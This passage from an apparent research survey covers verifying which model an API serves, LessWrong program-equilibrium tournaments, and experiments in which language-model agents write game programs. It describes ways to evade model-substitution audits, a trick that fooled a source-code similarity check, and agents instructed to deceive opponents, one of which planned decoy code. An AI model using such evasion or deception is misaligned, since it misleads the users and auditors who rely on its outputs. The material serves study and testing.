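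Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical answers only on the same hardware and software, but two companies may have different GPUs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports bit-identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, though only for one type of layer in the model. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, records how the server grouped the requests and does not slow it down. Software can use this record to recompute the output exactly, even on a different NVIDIA GPU.

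Exact repetition also makes it simple for players to check a move. *DiFR* (2025) notes that a verifier can rerun the model once and see whether the output is the same. But the verifier needs the weights and every input, which the other company may want to keep secret.

### Testing which model an interface serves

Often a user sees only a model's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to test whether those answers could have come from the model the provider advertises. The test takes answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, and counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same symbol in the same position. If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets should match about as often as two from the same set.

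With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of no more than a dollar per test. Eleven of the services gave answers that didn't fit the published weights.

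Later work confirms that a complete swap is easy to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tested all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another, using 250 requests per test, 50 for each of five prompts. In all 240 cases, the results were clearly different from those for honest providers.

A provider can make detection harder by swapping models only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) tried this with 10% of requests. With 200 requests, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected the swap, and neither did a rank-based test from 2025. The paper's own method measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, and counts the extreme cases. It caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it never caught the swap, even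 with 400 requests.

### One move among many

A player in a one-shot game needs to know what the opponent will do this time. Suppose a provider swaps in a different model for one request in 1,000, and a perfect test recognises every swapped answer. The probability that 200 test requests catch at least one swap is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the provider swaps models only when real money is at stake, and never during tests, the probability is zero. Such a swap is an undetectable deviation as Duclaux and colleagues define it.

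Testers can try to make their requests look like ordinary ones. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this because a provider might send suspicious requests to the genuine model. But in a program game, the opponent has to learn what the game is to play it, and it is hard to make a large payment look like a routine question.

The provider may be able to change an agent's behavior without changing the model. *API-TAIL* accepts services that add their own standard instructions to every prompt, because many honest providers do this. One sentence in those instructions can be enough to make a cooperative agent defect.

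## What happens when people and language models write the programs

The theorems show which pairs of programs are stable once players have submitted them, but not which programs people would write. Users of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, have held several tournaments to test this, and researchers have since had language models write the programs. Source-text matching played a large part in only one of these contests, and the winner of that contest got past the check.

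### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a language in which programs can easily take apart and run other programs. The function received its opponent's source code, but not its own, and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector, so nobody could gain by failing to halt. Each program played every other program once. The entrant with the highest total score won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

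Mennen (2013) reported in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* that the top three of the 21 entries ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected with probability 80%. It happened to cooperate in only one of its 20 games, and luck this good had a probability of about 7%.

Random programs did well because many other programs ran the opponent's code once or twice to see what it would do. A random program can cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the actual game. A few entrants guarded against this, but most hadn't expected so much randomness.

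One participant then repeated the whole tournament 100 times, which changed the ranking:

| Entrant | What the program did | Official score | Average over 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Margaret Sy** | defected 80% of the time | 39 (1st) | 34.95 (3rd) |
| **rpglover64** | chose at random, 50–50 | 38 (2nd) | 32.03 (7th) |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | chose at random, 50–50 | 36 (3rd) | 32.48 (6th) |
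| **selbram** | defected in every official game | 34 (joint 4th) | 36.15 (2nd) |
| **Quinn** | cooperated only with three CooperateBots | 33 (joint 7th) | 37.08 (1st) |

The two programs that did best once luck was averaged out had defected against nearly everyone. Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent who ran it twice would exceed the time limit and lose a point. The delay didn't directly raise Quinn's own score, but it helped because only the top rank won a prize. Several participants objected that such a prize had turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a different game.

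Selbram's program tested whether an opponent could correctly reproduce its own code before imitating that opponent. Selbram had expected many similar entries and a lot of mutual cooperation. In the official games, however, the program had no opponent to cooperate with, so it ended up as a defector, which Selbram had not intended.

A CliqueBot would have had the same problem, because the rules forbade entrants to copy each other's code. Someone who posted a template for a shared program before the deadline was told that using it would break the limit of one entry per person. A CliqueBot might still have scored well by defecting against everyone. One participant found that all but two of the programs that cooperated with selbram's program would also have cooperated with a DefectBot.

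Entrants did discuss looser comparisons. One proposed cooperating with any program whose first 117 characters matched, but another pointed out that a defector could keep those characters and change their effect later in the text. After the tournament, someone complained that the task required writing a program that understands code, since it would have to recognize that "defect" and "if 1, defect" are equivalent. Others replied that running the code handles such cases, unless the code behaves randomly.

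Some programs relied on much cruder signs. The one that came last searched its opponent's code for particular words. It cooperated with selbram's program because the code contained "quine", and it would have cooperated with a DefectBot because the code contained none of the words it treated as warning signs. Another entrant's program tried to recognise itself, and its author invited future contestants to put the token "LightninRoy" in their code. The token is a green beard in Howard's sense, since a defector can include it too.

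The ranking depended heavily on who entered. The pool had three CooperateBots, four programs that played at random and no plain DefectBot. One commenter thought the most ambitious entrants had prepared for one another and neglected the simple programs that made up much of the field.

A 2014 follow-up tournament let programs run each other but not read each other's source code. A commenter on *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* (2014) noted that this made clique strategies impossible.

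### A clique and an impostor

A contest that LessWrong user lsusr (2020) announced in *The Darwin Game* tested exact matching. On each turn, two programs each named a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to at most 5, each program scored its own number, and otherwise both scored nothing. Two programs could cooperate by having one play 2 while the other played 3, then swapping each turn. Each pairing lasted at least 100 turns, and a program's share of the total points determined its share of the next round's population. Programs could read each other's Python source. Two copies of the same entry automatically received the maximum score, so a program didn't need to be a CliqueBot to cooperate with its own copies.

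A participant called Vanilla_cabs wanted different people's entries to cooperate too, and proposed a shared program, CloneBot. Ten players pledged to submit it. Since players could break their pledges, each CloneBot would check its opponent's text and cooperate fully only with other clones. The players also wanted a chance to beat one another, so the text had a blank for each player's own code, which would run only from round 90. They hoped the clones would have eliminated everyone else by then.

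CloneBot also used the blank to decide which of two clones would play 3 first. It compared the contents of the two blanks and used the round number to alternate the advantage.

CloneBot's blank could hold whole instructions, unlike the single-bit blank in the XOR lottery, so the check had to ensure that those instructions stayed inside the blank. Vanilla_cabs knowingly left one hole in an early version to find out who would report it. Only one of the members who saw the code early reported it. Another found the hole but kept quiet, planning to use it.

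A member called Multicore spent more than eight hours looking for a way around the final version. CloneBot's check first split the opponent's text into lines with a standard Python function, `splitlines`, which treats an obscure character called the group separator as a line break. Python doesn't treat it as one when it runs a program. Multicore replaced the line breaks after a comment with group separators. The check still identified the text as CloneBot, but when Python ran it, the rest of CloneBot's instructions were part of the comment, so Python skipped them and ran Multicore's own code.

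The check was in effect a faulty normaliser, like the one the Java defector fooled. A member of the clique later said they could have fixed this flaw by not using `splitlines`.

Eight of the ten players submitted genuine clones. In the final game, all eight clones died out by round 49, long before their private code could run. Multicore's program cooperated with the clones but could treat other programs differently. It outlasted all the others, the last of which disappeared in round 1,208.

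This was a single run, so it's hard to tell how much the trick contributed. lsusr's *The Mutant Game* (2020) describes an earlier run in which the game software had errors. Only the clones and the impostor were left by round 50 of that run, and a genuine clone eventually won.

Simulation was risky too. One entrant's program contained code that tried to make any opponent that ran it play 0 from then on. Multicore had feared something like this, so he simulated only programs with at most two opening brackets. The only programs that qualified were ones two acquaintances had submitted to help him.

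### Can language models predict a program's moves?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. For each one, a model had to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers also removed the comments and replaced the class names, which often give a strategy away, and in a third version scrambled nearly all names. These are some of the shares of correct answers:

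| Model | Original code | Class names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **Kimi K2, reasoning step by step** | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| **Kimi K2, answering at once** | 80.1% | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Even the best of these models misjudged about one program in eight, though newer models have since overtaken them. Programs that randomise were harder to predict. Scrambling the names made little difference to the stronger models, so they weren't relying mainly on familiar names, though they may still have recognised well-known strategies from their structure.

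The test is easier than a player's task. In the test, a model has to work out how a program treats CooperateBot, whereas a player has to work out how the program will treat the player's own code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also didn't measure how often models misjudged their opponents in the games that followed.

### Language models as players

In the main experiment, two agents running on the open model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. One base game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated for ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

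The agents exchanged code in this way:

1. Each agent sees the history so far and the program its opponent submitted last time.
2. It describes a strategy in words, then writes it as a Python function.
3. The two functions play the base game. Each receives its own source text and the opponent's *current* source text.
4. The agents see the results and write new programs.

The researchers ran each pairing ten times, with ten such cycles per run. Each agent had one of three instructions. *Score maximisers* were told only to get the highest score they could. *Cooperative* agents were told to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deception, while defending themselves if necessary. *Deceptive* agents were told to mislead the opponent where this helped, including by how their code looked.

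Each program received both texts, so it could easily have tested for an exact match. But the agents wrote their programs separately, so the texts would rarely be identical unless both agents settled on one of their earlier programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report how many programs contained such a test. Running on the same model didn't help either, because the published prompts don't mention that the opponent does so, and the programs could compare only each other's text.

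The researchers measured how much each program used its opponent's code by tracing where that text went inside the program. This use was highest in the first cycle and then fell sharply. The agents still reacted to each other, but between games, by reading the last program and writing a new one. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the changes and judged only 9.9% unrelated to what the opponent had done.

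GPT-4o's analysis also showed that the instructions shaped the strategies. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly. Score maximisers did some of both. All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents, but deceptive agents didn't score much higher than their opponents.

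In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent read its opponent's last program and worked out that it always headed for a coin by a fixed rule. The agent noted that the opponent inspected its code only for a meaningless detail about how it moved. It then wrote a program that copied the opponent's rule, used it to predict the reply to each possible move, and chose the best move. The agent planned to hide this behind harmless function names and a decoy that looked like a simple strategy, but the finished program left out the decoy. The program never read the opponent's current code, so its predictions would have failed if the opponent had changed its rule.

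### Why reading code mattered less over time

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler with each cycle as the agents dropped their code analysis and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. With ten rounds to play, a program can observe whether its opponent cooperates and respond in the next round, which is often easier than predicting its behavior from source code. This isn't possible in a one-shot game, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have found CliqueBot or something better for that case.

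The models' training data also probably included a great deal about tit-for-tat. Their prompts stated the number of rounds, which in theory removes the reason to reciprocate. The agents reciprocated anyway, perhaps because the literature on the repeated game recommends it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that such texts may have influenced the strategies. They included the Coin Game partly because it has no equally famous solution, and in that game the programs grew more complex over most of the run.

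The researchers then used replicator dynamics to find out which instruction would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, score maximisers took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of deceptive agents.

The competitors here are three instructions, each of which led to many different programs, whereas Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of fixed programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the results approximate program equilibria. This claim is much weaker than Tennenholtz's, because nobody checked whether another program would have done better against the ones submitted.

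### Asking a model to compare code

In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, not just exact copies. Two agents wrote their programs without coordinating, and the programs played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Over ten games, they cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

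Two independently written CliqueBots would cooperate far less than this, but it isn't clear that similarity was the reason. The prompt also advised the model to consider cooperating at first and to fall back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat if the analysis was inconclusive. Two tit-for-tat programs cooperate in every round without reading each other's code.

The experiment also included no program designed to defect while looking similar. The methods the prompt suggested would have been easy to fool. One was to count how often the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's text. Another was to assume that a program of fewer than five lines is simple and perhaps cooperate with it, but DefectBot is only two lines long.
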